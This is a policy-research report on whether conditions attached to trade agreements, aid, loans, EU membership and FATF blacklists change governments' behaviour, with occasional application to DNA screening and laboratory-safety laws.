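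*How Sustainable is the EU-Mercosur Agreement?* (Eckes and Krajewski, 2025), a legal analysis commissioned by a network of climate groups, reports that trade officials tend to see these clauses as deterrents. As with GSP+, a count of penalties leaves out any breaches that the threat prevented, but the threat is also weaker if the EU seldom carries it out. Suspension needs the support of many member governments, which have different exporters and allies to protect.

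### Counting the promises that bind

In *Beyond the WTO?*, Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir (2010) searched 14 European and 14 American trade agreements for commitments on subjects outside the WTO's mandate, such as labour standards. The European agreements contained almost four times as many as the American ones, but much of their text was too vague or weakly worded to enforce. Horn and colleagues called this "legal inflation". Once they excluded the unenforceable text, the American agreements contained more binding commitments than the European ones. A promise to "endeavour to strengthen" DNA screening, for example, gives arbitrators almost nothing to rule on, but they could rule on a promise that every provider will screen every order.

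Legally enforceable provisions on subjects outside the WTO's mandate are still fairly common. Conconi cites a later count by Hofmann and colleagues, covering 279 agreements and 52 policy areas, in which more than a third of the agreements had at least one. But an agreement counts even if its only such provision has little to do with safety or human rights.

Trade agreements are poorly suited to conditional rewards, even when they are precisely worded. Borchert, Conconi and colleagues (2021), in *The Pursuit of Non-Trade Policy Objectives in EU Trade Policy*, point out that world trade law requires such agreements to free substantially all trade between their members. The EU therefore cannot withhold a large share of its tariff cuts until a partner has applied a convention, or add further cuts for good performance as it does under GSP+. It gives its main reward when the agreement takes effect,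 and suspending the agreement later would hurt the EU too. Borchert and colleagues conclude that unilateral preferences are better suited to rewards and penalties.

A legally enforceable promise on labour rights can have little practical effect. The United States brought a labour case against Guatemala under their regional trade agreement, which allowed penalties. In 2017, nine years after unions first complained, the arbitrators accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting dismissed workers at several workplaces. The United States still lost because it had not shown that these failures affected trade in the way the agreement required.

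The European Union could not impose a penalty in its dispute with South Korea, which had promised to work towards ratifying the basic labour conventions. A panel of experts criticised Korea's union law in January 2021, and Korea ratified three of the conventions that April. Unlike the law that Guatemala neglected, the conventions already had a sponsor in government, because President Moon Jae-in had promised to ratify them. The complaint may therefore only have strengthened a government that wanted to act.

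### Do the clauses change what governments do?

*Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton 2005) provides the best-known evidence that binding clauses work. The study followed 177 countries from 1972 to 2002, using a scale of how often governments killed, tortured or imprisoned their opponents. It distinguished "hard" standards, which tie trade benefits to respect for human rights, from "soft" ones, which only declare support for those rights. Members of agreements with hard standards tended to become less repressive, while soft standards and ordinary human rights treaties brought no consistent improvement.

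Hafner-Burton's comparison controls for factors such as income, democracy and past repression, but governments that already intend to comply may be more willing to accept a hard clause. When Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) matched countries that joined such agreements with similar countries that did not, the benefit of hard standards largely disappeared. Matching can't account for intentions that the data don't capture, so this doesn't prove that the clauses have no effect. But it makes Hafner-Burton's result a weak basis for expecting a hard clause to change how a reluctant government acts.

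A clause might also have most of its effect before it is legally binding. In *Ex Ante Due Diligence*, Kim (2012) studied developing countries from the early 1980s to the mid-2000s and found that those that later signed trade agreements with the United States improved their protection of workers beforehand. A country that wants an agreement has to overcome resistance from American unions and a sceptical Congress, and it knows that a poor labour record could block the deal. Studies that measure only changes after signature would miss these improvements and might wrongly conclude that the agreement had no effect.

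The same pattern could arise if Washington prefers partners that are already reforming. Individual cases help separate the two explanations, because some reforms followed specific American demands. Colombia signed an agreement in 2006, but the U.S. Congress did not approve it until October 2011, six months after Colombia accepted a detailed plan to protect trade unionists. *Greening Up* (Bastiaens and Postnikov 2017) found a similar difference in timing for environmental policy. Partners of the United States, which can impose sanctions, improved during negotiations, while partners of the European Union, which relies on dialogue, improved afterwards.

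If the American pattern holds generally, a government that wants its trading partner to pass a safety law should ask for it before ratifying the trade agreement. This works well for getting the law passed, but applying it takes years, and by then the partner already has market access.

The most encouraging environmental result concerns forests. Trade agreements often speed up deforestation by making it more profitable to clear land for crops and cattle. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and Ruta, 2021) used satellite images to compare agreements with provisions on forests or biodiversity to similar agreements without them. The provisions were associated with a large enough reduction in forest loss to offset the entire increase seen under the other agreements. The effect was strongest in tropical developing countries.

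Satellite data avoid one common weakness of such studies, because a government can't improve its score by filing better reports. It is still a problem that governments choose which provisions to accept. The result also concerns a narrow promise about something visible from space, which may be why it is more encouraging than Manchin and Santi's findings on broader outcomes.

### Complaints against single factories

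In July 2020, the United States, Mexico and Canada replaced their old trade agreement with one that includes an unusual procedure for labour complaints, the rapid response mechanism. It lets the United States act against a single factory in Mexico that denies its workers the right to organise or bargain collectively. Anyone in the member countries, including the workers, can submit evidence. If American officials find it credible, they ask Mexico to investigate within 45 days, and they can delay the final customs settlement on the factory's goods in the meantime. If the two governments can't agree on a remedy, a panel can examine the case. The United States may eventually charge duties on the factory's products or, if the factory is a repeat offender, refuse the products entry.

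The first case concerned a General Motors pickup truck plant in Silao. The ordinary American tariff on pickup trucks is 25%. Mexican officials had stopped a vote on the plant's union contract in April 2021 after finding that someone had destroyed ballots. The United States requested a review in May. The workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August, elected an independent union the following February, and soon won an 8.5% pay rise. By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than thirty times, and most cases ended in an agreed remedy, such as a fresh vote, reinstatement or back pay, without a tariff.

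Here the link between complaint and result is much clearer than in the studies of whole countries. The cases follow the same factory, union and vote before and after a specific request, and the changes came within months of it. They don't show whether conditions improved in factories that nobody complained about. American officials also choose which complaints to pursue and have reason to prefer those they expect to win. The mechanism also has legal limits. In 2024 the first panel to rule, in a dispute over the San Martín mine, decided that it had no jurisdiction.

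Mexico's national labour reform also helped. To secure the trade agreement, Mexico passed a new labour law in May 2019, before the US Congress voted, and then required workers to approve existing union contracts by secret ballot. Only about 30,000 of an estimated 139,000 contracts had won approval by the deadline in May 2023. Many of the others had existed only on paper or had protected employers from real unions. The United States also promised $180 million over four years for labour projects in Mexico. The factory complaints had the support of a new law, this funding and a Mexican government that favoured reform, so they may not succeed in a country without these.

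The mechanism penalizes the company that breaks the rule and lets its law-abiding competitors keep their tariff cuts, which the Union has not managed to do in GSP+. A similar procedure could target a DNA maker that fills decoy orders for dangerous sequences. It would suit a risk that comes from identifiable companies but would be much less useful against a government's own laboratory, which may export nothing.

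Mexico has far less power under this procedure than the United States. It can bring a complaint about an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order from the American labour board. Mexican negotiators accepted this imbalance because their country sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States.

### The Paris clause in the EU–Mercosur agreement

The European Union had to bargain on more equal terms with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, the four Mercosur countries that signed a trade deal with it in January 2026. The negotiations took more than 25 years. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the final rounds added stronger commitments on deforestation and gave Mercosur more freedom in areas such as public procurement.

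The EU-Mercosur agreement makes membership of the Paris Agreement on climate change an essential element. Each party must "remain a party, in good faith" to Paris and its parent convention, according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *EU - Mercosur Partnership Agreement* (2026). A footnote excludes later amendments and decisions under those treaties unless the parties agree otherwise, so a stricter target adopted at a future climate conference would not automatically become part of this obligation.

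Nobody has tested what "good faith" requires. The Commission's factsheet *Trade and Sustainable Development* describes both leaving the Paris Agreement and seriously breaching it as grounds for suspension. Eckes and Krajewski accept that "good faith" covers more than leaving, but they doubt the Commission's suggestion that Brazil would violate the clause merely by missing its own target on illegal deforestation. The Paris Agreement obliges countries to set and pursue targets, but not to meet them. The Veblen Institute's *Key Insights into the Final EU Mercosur Agreement* describes a harder case, in which Argentina withdrew its negotiators from the 2024 climate conference after three days and the deal still went ahead. Argentina's government had also talked of leaving the Paris Agreement, but the country was still a member when it signed the deal. The clause may have helped to keep Argentina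 in, though other considerations may have too, and staying in does not by itself cut emissions.

The parties also limited the penalty. They may suspend the agreement only as a last resort, for a particularly serious and substantial violation, and must prefer measures that disturb trade least. In the version published by Uruguay's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), a breach of the human rights or weapons clauses by one Mercosur country can justify suspending the agreement with all four, but a breach of the Paris clause can't. This protects Uruguay from losing its market if Argentina breaches the Paris clause, but it also removes any reason for Argentina's neighbours to press it on climate to protect their own exports.

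The Union split the deal into a broad partnership agreement, which every member state must ratify, and an interim trade agreement that can start sooner. *The trade pillar of the EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement*, a European Parliament summary, records that the Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreements were lawful. The trade agreement has nonetheless applied provisionally since 1 May 2026. Its final chapter, in the Brazilian government's *General and Final Provisions*, lets either side act on a breach of the essential elements as if the partnership agreement were already in effect. This addresses critics' fear that the Paris clause would go unused while trade continued.

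The deal contains three very different remedies:

| | Paris clause | Sustainability chapter | Rebalancing mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Leaving Paris, or failing to remain in it in good faith | A broken promise on labour, forests or the environment | A measure that substantially reduces a trade benefit, even if it breaks no rule |
| Who decides | The complaining government | Experts, who can only recommend | Arbitrators, whose authority both sides must accept |
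| Time needed | About a month after notice | More than a year | About six months |
| Possible result | Partial or full suspension | A public report and further talks | Compensation or withdrawal of trade benefits |

The rebalancing mechanism protects exporters from the other side's new rules. Mercosur's governments worried that the Union would grant them a quota for beef and then keep it out with environmental laws. The interim agreement, whose text is on the World Trade Institute's site, therefore defines a "measure" to include laws that were not yet fully in operation when negotiations ended. That wording could cover the Union's law against imports linked to deforestation and its carbon border levy. Brazil's government, in its factsheet *Acordo de Parceria Mercosul-União Europeia*, presents the mechanism as protection for exporters if the Union's internal measures undermine the advantages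 they have won.

The Commission replies that such complaints are possible only in exceptional circumstances and can't force anyone to repeal a law. Eckes and Krajewski respond that the Union might still have to compensate for its law by admitting more of some other product, and that officials may weaken new rules to avoid a dispute. Similar complaints have been rare at the WTO, so the practical effect may be small. But the mechanism makes it harder for the Union to add conditions after an agreement is made, the practice many exporting countries most resent in its environmental policy.

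Brazil can get a binding ruling in about half a year if it loses the value of a beef quota. If the Union believes that Brazil has broken its promise to take measures to halt deforestation from 2030, it can get only a report, according to the Brazilian government's copy of the sustainability chapter. The Union could instead try to suspend the agreement under the Paris clause, but that would harm its own economy. An assessment for the Commission estimated, on cautious assumptions, that a trade deal would raise the Union's output by €10.9 billion by 2032 and Mercosur's by €7.4 billion. Mercosur would gain three times as much relative to the size of its economy, so it has more to fear from suspension, but the Union has more to lose in absolute terms.

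### India's terms

The trade agreement that the Union and India concluded in January 2026 also has a sustainability chapter, but neither side can take a complaint under it to the panels that settle trade disputes. In June 2022, the Commission had announced that it would seek trade sanctions for serious breaches of the Paris Agreement and core labour standards. It secured them in the Union's agreement with New Zealand, which covers conduct that materially defeats the purpose of the Paris Agreement, but not in the one with India. India has also long resisted the Union's weapons clause.

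India has argued for decades that labour standards belong in the International Labour Organization and climate targets in the climate talks, where poorer countries have more say. It suspects that rich countries would use enforceable clauses to protect their own industries. It also emits much less carbon per person than the Union does, so it thinks it unfair for the Union to be able to punish it over climate. European negotiators could answer that an unenforceable promise will do little for Indian workers, but they needed the agreement too. India's tariffs on European goods were high, reaching 110% on cars, and the Commission expected the deal to save European exporters about €4 billion a year in duties. Alongside the deal, the Union planned €500 million to help India cut emissions.

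European exporters save about as much in duty under the Mercosur deal as under the India deal, so the value of the market to them doesn't explain why Mercosur accepted a Paris clause and India refused. Mercosur gave up little by accepting the clause, since its members all belonged to the Paris Agreement already, and the clause helped the Commission answer European critics of beef imports. In return, Mercosur obtained the rebalancing mechanism. India's refusal was more credible because it had rejected any enforceable labour or environmental promise in earlier negotiations.

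New Zealand probably accepted sanctions partly because its market is small, but it also supports strong climate clauses and expected to keep its promises. The EU therefore secured its strictest terms from a partner that hardly needed them. An enforceable clause on DNA screening would probably follow the same pattern, with countries that already screen agreeing early and large economies that don't screen resisting most.

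A country with enough bargaining power can also set conditions of its own. In its 2024 agreement with Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, India accepted a sustainability chapter that is also exempt from dispute settlement. The four countries agreed to aim for $100 billion of investment in India over 15 years, and India reserved the right to withdraw some of its tariff cuts if the investment falls short.

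## Aid and loans with policy conditions

The most-favoured-nation rule covers trade but not aid, so donors can attach almost any condition to their money. Some agree a sum in advance and release it in instalments as the government carries out its promises, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) usually do. Donors who do this often pay for reforms that never happen. Others give money only to governments that have already reformed, so a government must take on the burden of reform before it can be sure of getting the money.

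### Why donors pay for reforms that never happen

Imagine that a donor promises a poor country $100 million for health clinics if the government passes and applies a law on laboratory safety. The law would cost the government $30 million in money and political support. The bargain then has three steps:

1. The donor announces the condition and sets the money aside.
2. The government decides whether to pass the law.
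3. The donor sees what the government has done and decides whether to pay.

If the government has not passed the law by step three, the donor can either pay anyway or refuse and leave patients without their clinics. A donor that cares about those patients will pay. The government expects this at step two, so it saves the $30 million and waits for the donor's money.

Let *p* be the chance that the donor pays after a reform, *q* the chance that it pays without one, *A* the sum promised and *c* the cost of the reform. The government gains from reforming only if

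(*p* − *q*) × *A* > *c*

In the example, the two chances must differ by more than 0.3. If the donor always pays, the two are equal, and even a much larger grant would give the government no reason to act.

Aid agencies also have less generous reasons to pay. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, traces them to the separation between the people who finance aid and those who receive it. Swedish taxpayers can't see whether a clinic in Tanzania works, and the patients who can see this can't vote in Sweden. Managers therefore judge staff by what is easy to observe, such as whether they have spent the budget. Svensson cites research on Sida, the Swedish aid agency, in which only 2% of the staff interviewed said that promotion depended on how their past projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments paid out as much as 40% of their annual funds in the last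 two months of the budget year.

A parliament or head office usually sets the amount of aid for each country before local managers decide whether to release it. By then the money typically has no other use, so a manager who withholds it gains nothing and may get a smaller budget the next year. Foreign policy adds to the pressure to release the money. Boyce (2002) lists donors' competing diplomatic aims and the duty to help people in danger among the obstacles to enforcing the conditions on aid to postwar Bosnia.

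In 1992 the World Bank found that borrowers had met about half of its conditions but had received nearly all of the money (Berlinschi 2014). Pakistan took 22 loans between 1970 and 1997 that required it to reduce its budget deficit, but the deficit stayed at 7% of national output. Ravi Kanbur, who represented the World Bank in Ghana in the early 1990s, came under pressure to release a loan even though the government had not met the conditions (Villanger 2003).

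Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposed giving withheld money another use. A donor would commit a single sum, say $200 million, to two countries and divide it after seeing what each had done. If aid does more good in a country that has reformed, the donor now has a reason to move the money there. With the same reform cost of $30 million, the two governments face these payoffs, in millions of dollars:

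| | The other government reforms | The other government does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reform | 70 | 170 |
| Do not reform | 0 | 100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma that works in the donor's favour, because it leads both governments to reform. It fails if the governments agree not to reform, which Svensson's model assumes they won't do. A donor that cares about patients would also find it hard to give one country no aid, though it could make the countries compete for only part of its aid.

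A donor can also lower *c* by paying for the reform, as the Multilateral Fund did for factories under the ozone treaty. This helps a government that lacks money, but not one that fears losing its supporters.

### Domestic politics and World Bank loans

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, studied 220 programmes in which the World Bank lent money for reforms such as freer trade or the sale of state companies. The Bank's independent evaluators judged that 36% had failed. These are the averages for the 182 loans with the fullest data:

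| | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that came to power by election | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Conditions in the loan | 45 | 44 |
| Size of the loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff weeks spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |

Successful and failed programmes differed considerably in political conditions but hardly at all in loan terms. Failed programmes received more supervision, probably because the World Bank assigned extra staff to loans that were going wrong. Once Dollar and Svensson corrected for this, neither the Bank's preparation nor its supervision had any measurable effect on success.

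A few facts about domestic politics correctly predicted the outcome in 75% of cases, while predicting success every time would have been right in 64%. These facts would still have helped the Bank anticipate some expensive failures. In the 1980s, for example, it approved four loans worth $212 million to Zambia, where an unelected government had held power for many years. The Bank cancelled less than 2% of the money, and its evaluators later rated three of the four programmes as failures.

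Dollar and Svensson conclude that donors should look for reformers rather than try to create them, but every programme in their data had a loan, so the study can't show what these governments would have done without one. It does suggest that adding a laboratory safety law to a long list of loan conditions would achieve little where the government opposes the law. Such a law might meet less resistance than the sale of a state company, which can eliminate thousands of jobs.

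### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF lends to countries that are running short of foreign currency, often when nobody else will, so its threat to withhold money should be unusually strong. Its Independent Evaluation Office (2007) examined loan conditions from 1995 to 2004 that called for changes in laws and institutions, and found that borrowers met only about half of them on time. They did better on taxes and public spending, which the IMF knows well, than on matters such as privatisation.

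The IMF interrupts programmes more readily than the World Bank did in its early adjustment lending. Mussa and Savastano (1999) found that more than a third of IMF arrangements between 1973 and 1997 paid out less than half of the agreed money. But in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) found that African countries with influential Western patrons were suspended for shorter periods after breaking their loan conditions. A government with such patrons has a high *q* even when the lender's rules are strict.

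Research on the social costs is divided. Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2017) studied 16 West African countries and found that each additional binding IMF condition was associated with a fall of about 0.25 percent in government health spending per person. IMF economists Clements, Gupta and Nozaki (2013) found that health and education spending rose faster in poor countries with IMF programmes. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns the number of conditions and the second concerns whether a country had a programme. Both are hard to interpret because governments borrow from the IMF during crises, which can reduce health spending and lead to more conditions.

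### Aid and democracy after the Cold War

If diplomatic interests weaken a donor's threats, conditions should work better when those interests fade. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning, 2004) tested this by re-examining data that showed a small positive effect of aid on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. It found the effect only in the years after the Cold War. During the Cold War, a Western government that cut off an African ally risked pushing it towards the Soviet Union, and rulers knew this. Rulers had more reason to take the threat seriously once the Soviet Union had stopped competing for allies.

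Gibson, Hoffman and Jablonski offer another explanation in *Did aid promote democracy* (2015). They argue that donors began to monitor their money more closely, which left African leaders with less to hand out to supporters and forced them to concede political rights to opponents. In their account, monitoring mattered more than threats to withhold aid. The end of the Cold War may have made both monitoring and threats possible, so the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

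Donors' strategic interests also continued to matter after the Cold War. Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, finds that authoritarian governments particularly important to donors could still use aid to resist democratic change. Researchers usually observe only the payments, not the reasons for them. As AidData's *Perceptions matter* explains, a country may receive more aid after an election because a donor had promised it, or simply because the donor approved of the election.

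### Rival lenders

A rival lender weakens a condition by giving the government another source of money. In the laboratory example, suppose the donor would keep its word, but another lender offered $80 million without conditions and the government could accept only one offer. The government would be $70 million better off if it passed the law and took the donor's money, but $80 million better off with the rival's money, so it would refuse the donor's offer.

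Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached 15% fewer conditions to its loans for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Hernandez concludes that the Bank loosened its terms to stay competitive. Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, explains that the Bank might instead have demanded more reforms if it thought Chinese lending was leaving countries with too much debt.

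Clark and Dolan (2021) disputed China's influence in *Pleasing the Principal*, finding that Chinese aid made no difference to how demanding the Bank's conditions were, while borrowers that sided with the United States got easier terms. A loan can have fewer conditions without being more lenient if the Bank drops only the trivial ones. Fewer conditions are therefore weak evidence that a borrower with Chinese money could avoid a safety law the Bank insisted on.

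### Money after reform

Paying aid only after the government has acted solves the problem at step three, because a donor that has promised nothing in advance can't be tempted to pay for a missing reform. But the reward may go to governments that would have reformed anyway. Svensson points out that few poor countries have the institutions that such schemes look for, so a donor that keeps to its standards will deny aid to many of the people it wants to help. If the donor also gives more to poorer countries, a government that reduces poverty may lose aid as a result.

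The government also has to trust the donor, because it must pay for the reform first, perhaps years before any money arrives. By then the donor may have a new leader or a smaller budget. If a donor breaks its promise, other governments will assign a lower *p* to its next one.

The United States tried to make the reward predictable with the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an aid agency that Congress created in 2004. The MCC published a scorecard for each candidate country, using figures mostly from outside organisations on matters such as corruption, civil liberties and vaccination. To qualify for a large grant, a country generally had to pass at least half of the indicators, including the one on corruption. The pass mark for most indicators was the median score of countries with similar incomes. Countries were therefore in a contest like the one Svensson proposed, and a country that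 improved could still fail if its competitors improved more.

Johnson and Zajonc (2006) found that potential recipients improved on 25% more indicators after the scheme began than before it, allowing for general trends. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012), in *Does conditionality work?*, focused on corruption and compared candidates with countries that had less reason to respond. Candidates improved markedly just after the United States announced the scheme, before any of them had received money. The effect weakened as governments became less certain about the timing and amount of the money.

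This is better evidence for conditional aid than most, because the comparison is based on which countries had the incentive rather than which received payments, and the effect faded when the promise of aid became less reliable. But corruption scores rest largely on the opinions of experts and businesspeople, and a new anti-corruption agency might improve those opinions before it had caught anyone. A scorecard for laboratory safety would risk the same problem unless it included inspection results.

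The MCC also stopped paying when governments broke its standards. It ended its grants to Madagascar after a coup in 2009 and to Mali after a coup in 2012. It could do so more easily than most agencies because it chose few countries and had others waiting.

### The offer of European Union membership

Membership of the European Union offers more than any aid programme. It brings access to the EU market, large subsidies and a vote on EU laws. In return, candidates must adopt the whole body of EU law. In *Governance by Conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) studied how this worked in the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. They expected a government to adopt EU rules if the conditions were clear, the reward was large and would come soon, the EU would admit countries that complied and refuse those that did not, and the changes would not hurt the government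 too much at home.

The evidence broadly supported them. Candidates adopted EU rules unevenly until the EU made a credible offer of membership and spelled out what it required. After that, they adopted the rules quickly across many fields. The EU could be strict because it needed any one candidate much less than the candidate needed it. Eight of these countries joined in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007.

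The offer did not sway leaders whose power depended on breaking the rules. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, kept harassing his opponents even though this led the Union to leave Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks in 1997. Slovak voters removed his coalition the next year, and the new government caught up in time to join in 2004. Reform also came after a change of government in Sri Lanka, where the Union had withdrawn GSP+.

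The Union has since made its promise of membership less credible. North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece that had blocked its path to membership for years. France blocked the opening of talks that October, and Bulgaria did so a year later over a different dispute. Politicians elsewhere in the Balkans now have good reason to doubt that the Union will reward unpopular reforms.

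After accession, compliance depended on the kind of rule. Sedelmeier (2008), in *After Conditionality*, found that in their first four years the new members complied with EU law better than most of the older ones. Yet Hungary's government began weakening the courts and independent media after 2010, and Poland's began taking control of the courts in 2015. The Union cannot expel a member, and it can suspend a member's vote only if all the other governments first agree that there has been a serious breach, but it can enforce ordinary EU law with inspectors, a court and fines. A technical safety law with similar enforcement might last too, but it would have much less protection if the reward for adopting it were a single payment.

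The Union now also makes its budget payments conditional. In December 2022 its member governments suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary over corruption and public contracts. A year later the European Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen money, one day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had carried out the required court reforms. The European Parliament disputed this and sued the Commission. Whatever the Commission's motive, other governments might now expect a donor to relax its conditions when it has urgent diplomatic goals.

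### Self-government and local support

The most basic objection to conditions is that citizens should choose their own laws. Mkandawire (2010) argues that outside pressure for market reforms narrowed the choices open to African governments and produced "democracy deficits". Debt and falling export prices had made these governments dependent on donors, and after the Cold War they could no longer play one donor off against another. The end of the Cold War, which in Dunning's account made donors' threats more credible, therefore also left elected governments less able to refuse conditions.

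Conditions can also turn a government's attention away from its own people, and reforms made mainly for donors have few defenders once the payments end. Svensson notes that officials spend much of their time persuading donors to keep paying, and cites an estimate that Tanzania had to prepare about 2,000 reports for donors and receive more than 1,000 delegations a year. When donors asked poor countries to write their own plans for reducing poverty, some governments concentrated on completing the documents that would bring in money.

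Defenders of conditions reply that governments are rarely united. A health minister may want a laboratory law that the finance minister won't fund, and outside money can settle the dispute. Dollar and Svensson suggest that loans can also help sincere reformers commit to their reforms, which reassures investors that a later cabinet won't easily undo them. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments’ Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, accepts that conditions can't produce lasting reform in an unwilling country but argues that aid has still had a useful influence on policy.

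The political scientist James Vreeland has shown that using conditions to help reformers can itself be undemocratic. He argues that some leaders seek IMF conditions to push reforms past opponents at home, and gives the example of Uruguay, which signed an agreement in 1990 without a pressing need for the money. Members of parliament who lose the vote may see foreign interference in what a finance minister calls support for reformers. The minister has a stronger case if the legislature could have rejected the law without losing aid that keeps people alive. This is a reason to offer extra money for passing a safety law rather than threaten to stop supplying medicines.

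### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Donors have much less to offer than they did two years ago. Aid from the main Western donors and their partners fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the total decline, and Germany, France, Britain and Japan made smaller cuts. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, with direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa down by 11.6%. It forecasts that total aid will be almost 10% below its 2025 level by 2028.

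The cuts reduce leverage by lowering *p* as well as *A*. The IMF's *Aid Is Falling Fast. What Can African Countries Do?* (2026) attributes them to donors' own decisions rather than to changes in the recipients' economies. A government that had met its conditions could therefore lose its aid alongside one that had ignored them. In the laboratory example, a promise of $100 million that the donor has an even chance of keeping is worth $50 million, which is still more than the law costs. If the donor also halves the sum, the promise is worth $25 million, which is less than the law costs.

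Swedlund and Lierl (2020) describe an earlier case in which donors paid money directly into recipient governments' budgets in return for access and influence over policy. The arrangement broke down when donors could no longer provide the money as promised.

Donors have also lost people who could check whether a government was meeting its conditions. *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended about 83% of the awards made by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and dismissed nearly all of its 10,000 staff. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Wood and Hill (2026) warn in *One battle after another* that this will not automatically bring the agency back.

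Scarcer aid could also strengthen some threats to withhold it. A donor with a small budget has plenty of other uses for the money it withholds, which is the situation Svensson wanted to create. Recipients would also struggle to replace that money, since the IMF finds that China and the Gulf states give too little to make up for the cuts. The remaining aid may therefore give a donor more influence per dollar, provided recipient governments believe the donor will pay.

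The United States has tested conditional aid with a new set of health agreements, under which African governments gradually take over the cost of their health services. ProPublica reports that the United States has signed agreements with more than 30 countries and that access to health data is central to them. The US government presents them as a way to build self-reliance and strengthen accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) raises the concern that the United States is using health aid to obtain natural resources and sensitive data.

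Some of the American terms resembled those that a treaty on catastrophic risk might include. The United States wanted countries to share biological specimens, and early samples of a new pathogen can help every country develop tests and vaccines. But a country that supplies a sample has no guarantee that it will get the vaccine, which is why Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007. Zimbabwe and Ghana withdrew from the talks over data and specimens, according to the Center for Global Development. Zimbabwe had called the $367 million offer it received "clearly lopsided" (Nyirandutiye 2026, *The challenge and opportunity of America First’s new health deals*).

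Zambia, which took World Bank money in the 1980s but carried out few of the required reforms, bargained openly over the terms of a health financing pact with the United States. It signed in October 2026, after the United States agreed to drop the clauses on specimens and patient data. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) puts the American share at $1.52 billion over five years. *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* (Cullinan, 2026) attributes a ten-month delay to American pressure for access to minerals, though Zambia's health minister said that minerals had never been part of the draft.

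The United States had more success with a narrower demand. In 2025 it said it would withdraw $50 million a year from Zambia's health sector over the theft of donated medicines. About a week before the signing, Zambia dismissed all 150 workers at the agency that distributes the medicines. The timing suggests that American pressure played a part, though the Zambian government also had its own reasons to stop the theft.

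## Publicly rating or blacklisting countries for their laws

Donors often fail to withhold aid from governments that break their promises. A public list of countries with weak laws can avoid this problem if private companies react to it on their own. The best-studied example is the list kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering and which now also covers terrorist financing. Firms in a listed country may find it harder and more expensive to borrow abroad or receive payments, even though the FATF can't fine anyone or close a market.

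### Why banks react to a list

Banks have to verify their customers' identities and examine risky customers more closely. Regulators fine banks that fail to do this, and Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. But the rules don't tell banks exactly which customers are risky. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained that the FATF's list gives them a clear signal, which they can easily add to the systems that score customers by country. One result, described in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), is that payments that software would have cleared automatically go to an employee for further checks, which makes them slower and more expensive.

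Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year by handling dollar payments for a bank in a small country, and spends $120,000 on compliance checks. If blacklisting the country raises the cost of those checks to $250,000, the New York bank will probably drop the client. It would keep a client that brought in $5 million a year, so small countries are more likely to lose their banking links. The blacklisted country has no obvious way to retaliate, because many foreign banks make these decisions separately and for commercial reasons.

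Governments still provide much of the pressure, since banks react to the list partly for fear that their own regulators might fine them. The European Union also requires its banks to apply extra checks to business with countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's. A public rating of countries' DNA screening laws or AI oversight would therefore have little effect unless insurers, lenders or buyers had a similar reason to avoid poorly rated countries.

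### From evaluation to removal

The FATF's process has five steps:

1. **Standards.** The FATF publishes 40 recommendations on laws, supervision and policing. Most countries are not members but have agreed to follow the recommendations through regional bodies.
2. **Peer review.** A team of about five experts examines a country's laws, visits for about ten working days, and rates both the laws and how well they work. The FATF's members discuss the report at least 27 weeks later and have the final word on it.
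3. **Observation.** A country with enough poor ratings normally has a year to make improvements before the FATF decides whether to list it.
4. **Listing and action plan.** The FATF updates its lists every February, June and October. A country on the "grey list" has promised to correct specific weaknesses by agreed dates.
5. **Removal.** Once the country has completed its plan, reviewers visit to confirm the reforms.

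The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (June 2026) names 22 countries and territories, including Kenya, Vietnam, Kuwait, Bulgaria and Monaco. That month the FATF removed Algeria and Namibia after successful visits and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq. The "black list" is for countries that have made too little progress or refuse to cooperate. In October 2025 it contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

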